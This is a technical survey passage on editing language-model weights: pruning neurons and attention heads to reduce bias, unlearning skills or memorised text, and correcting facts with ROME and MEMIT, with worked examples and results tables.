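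The evidence on gender is more direct. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared gender stereotypes, such as those attached to "nurse", with what they call factual gender, which is part of a word's definition, as with "sister". For each kind of prompt, they looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour. They then tested circuits from one kind of prompt on another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for guessing gender from stereotypes fully reproduced the model's performance at stating gender from a pronoun, as in "She identifies as female".

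Removing the neurons most relevant to gender bias sharply reduced the model's ability to predict factual gender. Bias benchmarks can hide this loss, because a model that can no longer predict whether "he" or "she" is correct will look fairer on sentences about nurses. The loss will show only on sentences where a word such as "sister" determines the gender. The five benchmarks in *Fairness Pruning* cover broad abilities and could easily miss such a loss.

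### Scores that measure the effect on the answer

Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, used a signed score on BERT. They turned sentences from a bias benchmark into 1,018 stereotypes, each linking a group to a trait, and had GPT-4o mini write ten prompts for each one with the group left blank. One example is "[MASK] are often accused of lacking work ethic", where the missing words are "young people". A neuron's score estimates how much it raises the probability P of the stereotyped group:

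score = a × (average of dP/da as the activation rises from 0 to a)

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a whole path rather than measuring it at a single point, so it handles nonlinear effects better than ordinary gradient scores. A neuron's score is positive if it promotes the stereotyped answer and negative if it suppresses it, so choosing the highest scores leaves the suppressing neurons in place.

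In the original BERT models, the method found an average of 1.3 to 2.5 neurons per stereotype. Setting these neurons to zero made the models less confident in the stereotyped answer in all nine categories of bias. As a control, Voria and colleagues measured perplexity on stereotypes from other categories. In one model, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.93 on the target prompts and 1.30 on the control prompts. In another, it rose by factors of 2.34 and 2.03. They call the effect selective, which is fair for the first model but doubtful for the second, where perplexity also doubled on the control prompts.

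Martra and colleagues attribute the difference between this clean suppression and their own mixed results to the direction of the score. That is probably part of the reason, but the tests also differed. Voria and colleagues measured the probability that their score was designed to find, using prompts about the same stereotypes, whereas Martra and colleagues used a separate benchmark. A lower probability for "young people" also does not show that the model treats age groups equally, since it may have replaced them with another group. Voria and colleagues also did not compare their edits with removing random neurons.

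The side effects were uneven. BERT-large's accuracy at classifying sentiment in developers' messages fell by 0.46, but this version had not been trained for the task, so its original score may have been partly luck. The scores of the versions trained for sentiment, tone and incivility did not change.

Attention heads are few enough that researchers can remove them one at a time and measure the result. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, did this for six models, from DistilGPT-2 to Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They had the models continue sentences about different groups and scored the toxicity of the continuations. For a prompt x,

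bias(x) = Σ |average toxicity over all groups − toxicity for group g|

with the sum over all groups g. If the toxicity is 0.6 for one group and 0.8 for another, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.2. The score of head h is

zₕ = average bias with the head − average bias without it

Heads with positive scores add to the bias, and those with negative scores reduce it. Zayed and colleagues first protect the heads that matter most for perplexity, then remove the highest-scoring heads among the rest. Protecting 30% of the heads worked best in five of the six models. Without this protection, pruning usually reduced bias more but often raised perplexity to unacceptable levels.

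The method reduced gender bias by 19% to 39.5% in four of the small and medium-sized models, by 23% in GPT-J and by 8% in Llama 2, with only a slight loss in language quality. Zayed and colleagues compared it with random pruning, which often made the models collapse, so the choice of heads mattered. They tested on prompts they had not used for scoring, but the scoring set contained about 10,000 prompts on gender, far more than the 70 pairs in *Fairness Pruning*. The measure also gives a bias of zero to a model that is equally toxic about everyone.

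In three small models, Zayed and colleagues found that attention heads that increased gender bias tended to increase bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation too. Removing those heads reduced all of these biases, though religious bias rose slightly in DistilGPT-2. These results suggest that some components affect bias against many groups. Ma and colleagues found less transfer between purchases and other topics, but the two findings are compatible because Ma and colleagues varied the subject of the prompts, while Zayed and colleagues varied only the group.

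### Developers, deployers and legal responsibility

Ma and colleagues conclude from the failure to transfer that the law should place at least part of the responsibility for bias on the deployer, who uses a model for a particular purpose, such as screening job applications. The developer who trains a general model could remove bias once for everybody if it came from a few general neurons, but the deployer is in a better position to find and correct bias that depends on the context.

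They cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which gives deployers of high-risk systems extra duties. They also cite *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about software that screens job applicants, in which they say the court accepted that the software's provider can be liable for discrimination as an employer would be. They doubt that liability should extend to the company behind the general model unless that company can obtain data from the deployer's use.

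The experiments support the narrower claim that anyone who prunes this model should test the edit on the task they will use it for. They cover one model, one pair of racial groups and one way of choosing neurons, and the edits that transferred poorly were also smaller. Even those edits removed more than a third of the difference in prices, and a developer could offer that reduction to every customer. Ma and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves, without private data from a deployer, and a developer could do the same for many common uses.

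In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used a different method that transferred much better. They computed directions in a model's activations that distinguish race or gender from artificial prompts about decisions such as hiring and lending, then used these directions on real résumés. At every layer, the method replaces an activation's position along the direction with the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If prompts about Black candidates average 2 along this direction and those about white candidates average 6, every prompt gets 4. Setting the position to zero instead left some models unable to give valid answers.

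In four open models, Karvonen and Marks's method, which uses steering rather than pruning, reduced differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1, across all the company descriptions and hiring rules they tried. All the tests concerned hiring, so they do not show that the method would also correct bias in prices. But they show that poor transfer may be a weakness of pruning by neuron scores and not a property of racial bias in general. Good transfer is not guaranteed with this approach either. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race-related directions, which roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the wording of the prompts changed.

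Their results do support Ma and colleagues on the need for testing in context. Models that seemed fair on simple prompts became biased when the prompts included details about a real company, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, the opposite of the racial bias in the purchase prompts. An edit that raises offers for Black sellers by removing neurons specific to Black names could therefore make a hiring system less fair, and a developer who tested only prices would not detect the problem.

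A legally responsible deployer may also be unable to make such an edit. Pruning requires access to the weights, which a company that rents a model over the internet does not have. Such a company can measure the model's bias in its own use, but only the developer can change the network.

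## Unwanted skills and memorised text

A developer may want to remove a whole ability from a model, such as writing code, or particular training data, such as a private document that the model can recite. Researchers call both machine unlearning. Removing an ability should make the model worse at a whole kind of task, whereas removing training data should ideally leave the model as it would have been without that data. With small networks, researchers can check the second result by training another network from scratch on the remaining data.

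### Removing a skill neuron by neuron

Pochinkov and Schoots chose coding as their main target because it is a powerful skill that has good datasets and poses little risk to research. Their importance scores measure how far a neuron's activation *a* is from zero, the usual value for most neurons. Two invented neurons, each with four recorded activations, show how the scores differ.

| Score | Calculation | Activations 0, 0, 0, 8 | Activations 2, 2, 2, 2 |
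|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | share of activations above zero | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean absolute value | average size of a, ignoring its sign | 2 | 2 |
| Root mean square | √(average of a²) | 4 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | √(average of (a − ā)²) | 3.5 | 0 |

The second neuron has a standard deviation score of zero because its activation is constant and therefore carries no information, but removing such a neuron can still do harm.

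Pochinkov and Schoots computed the scores from 100,000 token predictions and ranked neurons by the ratio of target to reference importance. They pruned all the feed-forward neurons in 50 steps of 2%, measuring both skills after each step. They tested OPT, Galactica and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, as well as RoBERTa and some vision transformers. The pairs of skills were code versus general text, Python versus code in many languages, and birds versus all other classes in ImageNet.

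In the largest OPT model, pruning reduced next-token prediction accuracy by about 80% on code and about 20% on general text. A model that began with 70% of code tokens and 50% of other tokens correct, roughly the scores of the smaller OPT-1.3B, would fall to 14% and 40%. When general accuracy had fallen by only 5%, code accuracy had fallen by about 35%. The pruning is clearly selective, but a model that loses a fifth of its general accuracy is badly damaged. Some of that loss may be a measurement error, because the general text still contained some code after the researchers removed everything labelled as coming from GitHub.

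Birds were easy to separate from other images. Separating Python from other code was harder than separating code from general text, presumably because programming languages have much in common.

Pruning feed-forward neurons was usually more selective than pruning attention neurons, which are single numbers in a head's output. The table shows the largest gap reached during pruning, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

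| Model | Gap when pruning feed-forward neurons | Gap when pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Removing whole attention heads worked even less well. In OPT-1.3B, it produced a gap of only 15.1 points on a more lenient measure of accuracy, compared with 65.6 for removing feed-forward neurons.

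Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off activations. OPT and Galactica had dropout in their feed-forward layers, while Pythia had none, and in Pythia the two kinds of neuron were equally selective. They had expected the opposite, because dropout should encourage a network to keep several copies of a skill. The models also differ in other ways, including training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dropout. The advantage may also depend on the task. When the aim was to keep code and forget general text, the ranking of the methods changed, and some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than random pruning.

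Recomputing the scores after each step made little difference at first but mattered more later, because pruning by the original scores sometimes made the model better at code again. Repeated pruning can also fail suddenly. In a test on toxic text, removing 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons from Llama-2-7B lowered its MMLU score only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second step of the same size, the score fell to zero and perplexity rose above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second step removed a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations. This risk is a reason to test the model after each step and keep the previous version.

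### Shrinking weights instead of removing them

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, edit single weights in image classifiers. They measure a weight's importance by its Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to the label:

Fᵢ(D) = average over D of (∂ ln p(label) / ∂wᵢ)²

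A weight has high Fisher information if small changes to it strongly affect the network's confidence in the label. The score squares this effect, so it doesn't show whether the weight raises or lowers that confidence.

The method compares the score on the target examples with the score on the whole training set. If Fᵢ(target) > α × Fᵢ(all), it multiplies the weight by

β = min(λ × Fᵢ(all) / Fᵢ(target), 1)

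and otherwise leaves it alone. The constant α determines which weights change, and λ determines how much they shrink. Suppose α is 10, λ is 1, and a weight of 0.5 has a score of 40 on the target examples and 2 on the whole training set. The ratio is 20, which is above the threshold, so β is 0.05 and the weight becomes 0.025. A weight with a ratio of 8 would not change.

The settings Foster and colleagues used leave dampening little room to treat borderline weights mildly, although they present it as gentler than pruning for that reason. Every selected weight has a ratio above α, so its β is below λ/α. With the settings above, which they used for most tests, each selected weight loses more than 90% of its value. For face recognition they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, so each one loses more than 99.8%, which is almost the same as pruning it.

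The owner needs to compute the training set's scores only once and can then delete the data, keeping one number per weight. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a variant that divides each ratio by the largest ratio in the same layer, which makes the threshold relative to the layer.

Foster and colleagues edited a ResNet-18 to forget mushrooms, one of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image dataset. Its accuracy on mushrooms fell from 80.12% to zero, and its accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.28% to 75.59%. They also ran a membership inference attack, which uses a network's outputs to predict whether an image was in its training data. The attack identified 95.2% of the mushroom images as training data before the edit and 0.2% after it, the same as for a network that had never seen them. Forgetting another class, rockets,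 changed only 1.7% of the weights. In a face recognition network, separate edits made each of five people unrecognisable and barely affected recognition of the others.

The method is less convincing for scattered examples, which is the usual situation when individuals ask a company to delete their data. Foster and colleagues made a network forget 100 random images from CIFAR-10. A network retrained without them still classified 94.1% of these images correctly, because it had learned from similar ones. The edited network's score of 93.6% was close to this, but so was the original's 95.3%. The original and edited networks were also equally close to the retrained one on the membership attack, so this experiment can hardly distinguish successful forgetting from no edit.

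Pochinkov and Schoots compared selective pruning with dampening on CIFAR-100. Selective pruning kept slightly more accuracy on the other classes. When the mushroom class was removed, for example, accuracy on the rest was 89.5% with pruning and 88.6% with dampening. However, the pruned network still recognised 3% of the mushrooms, while the dampened network recognised none. Dampening does not mathematically guarantee forgetting, and Foster and colleagues expect repeated deletions to degrade the network eventually.

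### Skills that depend on a few attention heads

Pochinkov and Schoots found whole heads a poor target for removing coding, but heads can matter a great deal for other skills. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that a model needs for mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming. Like the image-classifier method COAR, theirs removes random groups of components and fits a regression to the results. It measures accuracy on a set of about 100 questions instead of the margin on one image, and it assumes that very few heads matter. If yᵢ is the accuracy in run i and rᵢₖ is 1 when head k is missing, it finds the constant b and the effects xₖ that minimise

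(1/2M) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σₖ rᵢₖ × xₖ)² + λ × Σₖ |xₖ|

where M is the number of runs. The last term pushes most effects to exactly zero. This makes it possible to estimate the effects of 1,024 heads from far fewer than 1,024 runs. The heads with the most negative effects are the ones to remove.

For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 runs, each with 2% of the heads missing, so each head was missing only about twice. They used questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, to identify five heads. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The general score is the average of four multiple-choice benchmarks.

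| Heads removed | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads, set to zero | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Five chosen heads, set to their average | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |
| Five random heads, set to zero | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

This is strong evidence that the choice of heads matters, because removing random heads lowered general test scores just as much but mathematics scores far less. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros preserves most of the effect, so the zeros explain little of it. The edit greatly weakens the skill but does not remove it, since the edited model still solves about 38% of the GSM8K problems, down from 78.5%.

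The skill may also be narrower than "mathematics". Two of the five heads account for 35 points of the drop on GSM8K. Earlier research cited by Bair and colleagues found that one of these heads attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. A model that cannot read the numbers will fail at word problems even if its reasoning is intact.

Results for other skills varied. Removing five heads lowered accuracy on a coding benchmark by 34.9 points in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 11.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B. General performance in Qwen-2.5-7B fell by 3.7 points. Swearing fell by 80% in Llama-3.1-8B, but this test used only 12 prompts, half of which had also been used to find the heads.

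The selection is unreliable with few runs. With 100 runs, the method found on average only half of the top two heads identified by removing each head separately. With 300 runs, it found two-thirds, and the loss on GSM8K increased to 52.4 points. The full search took more computation than these runs alone, because Bair and colleagues also tried several numbers of runs and group sizes for each skill.

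Some attention heads had to be excluded because almost every task depends on them. Removing one such head from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's mathematics score by 81.3 points, its coding score by 63.4 and its general performance score by 37.9. The edited model often repeated a single sentence. A user who studies only one skill could mistake such a head for one specific to that skill.

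Bair and colleagues tried to find heads for dangerous knowledge, and their results show that a lower benchmark score can be misleading. WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, no method they tried lowered the WMDP score much. In the two smaller Llama models, removing one head reduced it to the level of guessing. But scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge in the same format, fell to guessing too, while the models did well on other tests. The head probably helps the model answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge, so the dangerous knowledge may still be accessible to anyone who asks in another way.

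### A trained alternative

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, argue that skills are spread over many components that also do other work, so removing whole components is too crude. They instead train a small change to every attention and feed-forward matrix:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

B and A are narrow matrices with a shared dimension r of 2, so the change to each matrix can act along only two directions. Training reduces the gap between the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. One penalty keeps the added term close to zero on ordinary text, and other penalties keep the trained matrices small and sparse.

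On Llama-3.2-1B, Fu and colleagues compared this with eight other ways of finding important components, each time adding noise to the ten highest-ranked ones. The clearest difference was on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Training lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points and left perplexity almost unchanged, at 11.2 compared with 11.1. The best of the other methods lowered accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104.

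Training's advantage in this comparison is less clear for other skills. Translation accuracy fell by 20 points with training and 18 with the best alternative. Each skill had only 200 to 400 examples, a tenth of them for testing, so this gap is less than one test question. The alternatives also added noise to large components, so their results are only weak evidence about pruning selected neurons. Training can adjust for side effects as it goes, while a method that scores components once cannot, but it needs tuning and a few hundred pairs of right and wrong answers.

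### Looking for the neurons that hold a passage

Researchers test whether a language model has memorised a passage by giving it the beginning and checking whether it writes the rest word for word. Such a passage is simplest to prune if a few neurons store it and do nothing else.

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang et al., 2024) examined this assumption with two benchmarks. As *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes them, the first uses cases where the right components are already known, so researchers can check whether a method finds them. The second measures what happens when researchers remove the neurons that a method selects. Localisation can find neurons that contribute to memorisation, but removing them often affects the model's memory of other passages too. This might suit a publisher who wants a model to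 stop reciting books, but it is a problem for a company that has to delete one person's records and keep, for example, the exact wording of laws.

### Removing flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, try to reduce recitation in general instead of looking for individual passages. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in some direction. The loss on a memorised passage is very sensitive to certain directions, but these differ between passages. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, while another has a curvature of 100 for one memorised text and 0 for the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.1. Average curvature is therefore low in directions that serve a single passage and higher in directions that many texts share.

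Computing the full curvature of a large model is impossible in practice, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix W, they collect the activations a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, and average their products:

A = average of a × aᵀ

G = average of g × gᵀ

Each of these matrices has eigenvectors, the directions along which the data vary independently, and eigenvalues, which measure the amount of variation. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A, and uᵢ and λᵢ those of G. The original matrix is then a sum of simple parts:

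W = Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ × uᵢ × vⱼᵀ, with cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ × W × vⱼ

The approximate curvature of each part is λᵢ × μⱼ. The method keeps the parts with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and sets the other cᵢⱼ to zero. If G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has 3 and 1, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1. Keeping 60% of the total of 20 then means keeping only the first part and deleting the other three.

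Merullo and colleagues tested the method on OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data. They computed A and G from about 20 million tokens of text similar to that data. This step requires no memorised examples, although they used some to decide which layers to edit. In the 7-billion-weight model, they edited two feed-forward matrices in each of three layers and kept 60% of the curvature.

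They compared it with BalancedSubnet, which uses memorised and ordinary passages to train a mask over individual weights, and with singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD edit deletes the directions in which a weight matrix has the least effect and needs no data to find them. The table shows the percentage of memorised passages that each version of the model still recited. The near-exact columns also count passages with up to a quarter of the tokens wrong.

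| Version | Training passages, exact | Training passages, near-exact | Historical quotes, exact | Historical quotes, near-exact | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 11.0 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 30.4 | 22.49 |
| Curvature | 3.4 | 8.8 | 16.1 | 23.8 | 22.84 |

All three edits worked on passages from the training data. BalancedSubnet did much worse on the quotes, which were unlike the passages it had trained on. A method that needs a list of what to forget may therefore miss anything not on the list. The SVD edit did almost as well as the curvature edit here, so much of the benefit may come from deleting weak directions of any kind. The evidence for curvature is stronger in the model with 1 billion weights, which still recited 27.7% of the quotes after the curvature edit and 39.6% after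 the SVD edit.

An experiment with images gives clearer evidence that the method removes memorised material. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images for a vision transformer random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. The edit reduced the share of these images that the network gave their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share it gave their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned to recognise the objects, but the memorised labels had been overriding that ability.

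### The cost in arithmetic and rare facts

The curvature edit raised the language model's perplexity by 20% and reduced performance on some kinds of task more than others. The table shows how much of its original score the edited 7B model kept on each kind.

| Task | Share of original score kept, % |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93 to 99 |
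| Factual questions from memory | 74 to 86 |
| Mathematics | 66 to 74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3 to 16 |

On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model up to 20 + 80 + 160, but then answered 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may depend on directions that few other tasks use.

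Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy on rarer ones, such as the heads of companies, fell by 78%. This fits the idea behind the method, because a fact that appears in few texts adds little to the average curvature. A user therefore cannot expect this edit to stop recitation and leave a model's knowledge of obscure subjects intact. The loss may be acceptable for a model that looks facts up in documents and uses a calculator.

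Arithmetic also shows why a part that a skill needs is not necessarily where the skill is stored. Bair and colleagues damaged arithmetic in one model by removing attention heads from the middle of the model, and Merullo and colleagues damaged it in another by editing late feed-forward layers. A calculation that passes through many components fails if any essential one is missing. Bair and colleagues also found that a model performed badly when it had little besides its task-specific heads, so those heads are necessary for the skill but do not contain all of it.

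### Whether removed skills and text come back

A skill that disappears from the tests may return if someone trains the model again, as *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) reports. This differs from compensation within a single run of the model, when other components make up for a missing one without any change to the weights.

Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to be more likely to remove a behaviour than methods that only cover it up. They did not test this, because retraining large models is expensive, but they recommended measuring how much training a pruned model needs to regain its old performance.

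The mathematics of training supports part of their expectation. A feed-forward neuron adds w_out × f(w_in · x + b) to the residual stream. Their method sets w_out, w_in and b to zero, and f(0) is also zero in these models, so the neuron's activation is zero. The gradient for w_out is proportional to that activation, and the gradients for w_in and b are proportional to w_out. All three gradients are therefore zero, and ordinary gradient descent cannot revive the neuron. But it can change all the other neurons, so a skill that returns must do so through those that were not pruned.

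Less complete edits are easier to reverse. Dampened weights are small but not zero, so training can increase them again. When Pochinkov and Schoots remove a whole attention head, they set to zero only its value weights, which produce the information it passes on. Its output weights still carry a gradient back to the value weights, so training can rebuild the same head.

Even training meant to improve a model can undo an edit. The SVD edit sometimes made a model's text incoherent, and Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may need more training afterwards. That training might restore the memorised passages, so the owner should test for recitation again once it is finished. The researchers did test whether memorised text came back when the prompt began at a different point in the passage. The curvature edit and BalancedSubnet were much less sensitive to this change than older methods.

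A useful retraining test also checks whether the edited model learns to code faster than a similar model that never had the skill, since any capable model can learn it from enough examples. Memorised text allows a simpler test, which is to train the edited model on text that does not contain the passage and then ask for the passage again. If the model recites it word for word, the information must have remained in the weights. Recovering removed abilities or text through training matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can download and train them.

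## Wrong facts and faulty code

Methods for correcting a language model's wrong facts edit its weights, because pruning could only make the wrong answer less likely. An edit can also supply the right answer, which the model's owner usually knows. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Researchers mostly test such methods with false statements, such as "The Space Needle is in Paris", because a model may already have partly learned a true one.

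### Facts as keys and values

In a feed-forward block, the neurons' activations form a vector k. The output weights W turn it into the vector v = W × k, which the block adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues call k the key and v the value. On this view, the last token of "Space Needle" produces a key that identifies the subject, and the value contains what the model has learned about it, including its city. Attention heads in later layers then carry this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Correcting a fact means changing W so that the same key produces a different value.

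Meng and colleagues chose a layer using a method called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly, and added noise to the subject's tokens. This lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one internal state at a time to its original value. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points.

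"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restored the outputs of feed-forward or attention blocks in runs of ten layers, because restoring a single block had almost no effect. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward blocks raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention blocks raised it by only 1.6. The paper's editing method, ROME, nevertheless changes just one feed-forward layer, the 18th.

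### The rank-one update

Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already stores and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training has made W the best fit to these pairs, so that W minimises ‖WK − V‖². It looks for new weights W′ that fit the old pairs as well as possible and map the new key kₙ exactly to the new value vₙ:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′kₙ = vₙ

Setting the derivative to zero gives

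W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkₙᵀ

where the vector Λ enforces the constraint. The old weights satisfy the same equation without the last term. Subtracting one from the other, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₙ)ᵀ

Putting this into W′kₙ = vₙ determines Λ:

Λ = (vₙ − Wkₙ) / (kₙᵀC⁻¹kₙ)

The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, which is a matrix of rank one.

The uncentred covariance matrix C records how strongly neurons are active in ordinary text and which are active together. For any other key k, the edit changes the layer's output by Λ × (kₙᵀC⁻¹k). Because C is inverted, this change is small along directions that ordinary text uses a lot, and the edit relies mainly on rarely used ones.

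Suppose a layer has two neurons that are active independently of each other, and their squared activations average 9 and 1. C is then diagonal, with entries 9 and 1. Let W be the identity matrix, so every value equals its key. The subject's key is (1, 1), and its value should change from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Then C⁻¹kₙ = (1/9, 1), kₙᵀC⁻¹kₙ = 10/9 and Λ = (0, 1.8). The first row of W stays (1, 0), and the second changes from (0, 1) to (0.2, 2.8).

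| Key | Value before | Value after ROME | Value if C is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the subject | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), common direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), rare direction | (0, 1) | (0, 2.8) | (0, 2) |

Both edits insert the fact, but ROME changes the common direction's value by only 0.2 instead of 1. It compensates with a larger change in the rare direction. Weighting the squared changes by 9 and 1 gives a total of 3.6 for ROME and 10 for the edit that ignores C.

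The correction requires only one fact, but estimating C requires a large text sample. Nobody has a list of the keys that a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activation vectors, collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. C has to be estimated only once per layer. The subject's key is an average over several short random texts that end with the subject's name.

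ROME finds the new value by gradient descent, in at most 20 steps. It adjusts only the layer's output vector, to make "Paris" likely after the prompt. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still describes it as a tower. One edit of GPT-2 XL took about two seconds. ROME therefore falls between training and training-free editing.

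### What a single edit changes

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts. For each edit, it tests whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, whether it still does so when the prompt is reworded, and whether it keeps the right answer for related subjects. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should still place other Seattle buildings in Seattle. The table shows percentages for single edits of GPT-2 XL.

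| Method | New answer preferred | Same, reworded | Related subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Knowledge Neurons, an earlier method that uses gradients to pick a few neurons and then changes their weights, hardly worked. Only ROME did well in all three columns.

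The edited model also used the new facts in free text, with some odd results. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit did not change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". Fifteen volunteers who compared texts found those produced after ROME edits more consistent with the new fact than those produced after the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. An edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate corrections.

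CounterFact's third measure changes the subject and keeps the type of question, so it misses damage to other facts about the edited subject. Such damage is likely because a token's state in a GPT model doesn't depend on the text after it. "The Space Needle" therefore has the same key whether the rest of the sentence is about its city, its architect or its height, and the edited layer returns the new value every time.

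*Precise Localization of Memories*, an anonymous submission to a 2025 conference, tested whether editing one fact changes a model's answers about others. After an edit that changed the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles, the model also gave Los Angeles as the previous host. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME left only 37.4% and 33.1% of answers unchanged on two sets of questions that the edits should not have affected. The paper's own method, FiNE, changes the output weights of the few neurons that contribute most to the old answer. FiNE left 84.2% and 54.2% of answers unchanged and inserted facts just as successfully, but the edited model's output was more repetitive.

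### Inserting thousands of facts at once

ROME has to reach the new value exactly, however large a change of weights this takes. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, dropped this requirement. Their method, MEMIT, minimises the total error on old and new facts together. If the columns of Kₙ and Vₙ are the new keys and values, the change to the weights is

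Δ = R × Kₙᵀ × (C₀ + KₙKₙᵀ)⁻¹, with R = Vₙ − WKₙ

C₀ is the average of k × kᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how much weight the old facts get.

For example, if a single neuron's output has to rise by 2 when its activation is k, ROME adds 2/k to the weight, which is 2 if k is 1 but 20 if k is 0.1. With the larger edit, the output for any other text that activates the neuron at 1 would also change by 20. MEMIT instead adds 2k / (C₀ + k²). With C₀ = 1, this is 1 when k is 1 and about 0.2 when k is 0.1. Both changes are small, but the output rises by only half the intended amount in the first case and 1% of it in the second.

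MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the state that the residual stream should have after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current state and this target, runs the model again, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining difference, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. If every edit works as intended, all six layers contribute equally.

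After 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME. ROME had begun to fail at 32 edits. With MEMIT, 73.7% of the answers about related subjects were right, down from 83.5% before editing. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to make the 10,000 edits.

In the same experiment, a model fine-tuned for comparison preferred the new answer in 99.4% of cases but could no longer write normal text. Choosing between two given answers is easier than writing one, so a high score on this test does not guarantee that the model will state the new fact when asked.

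### Damage from successive edits

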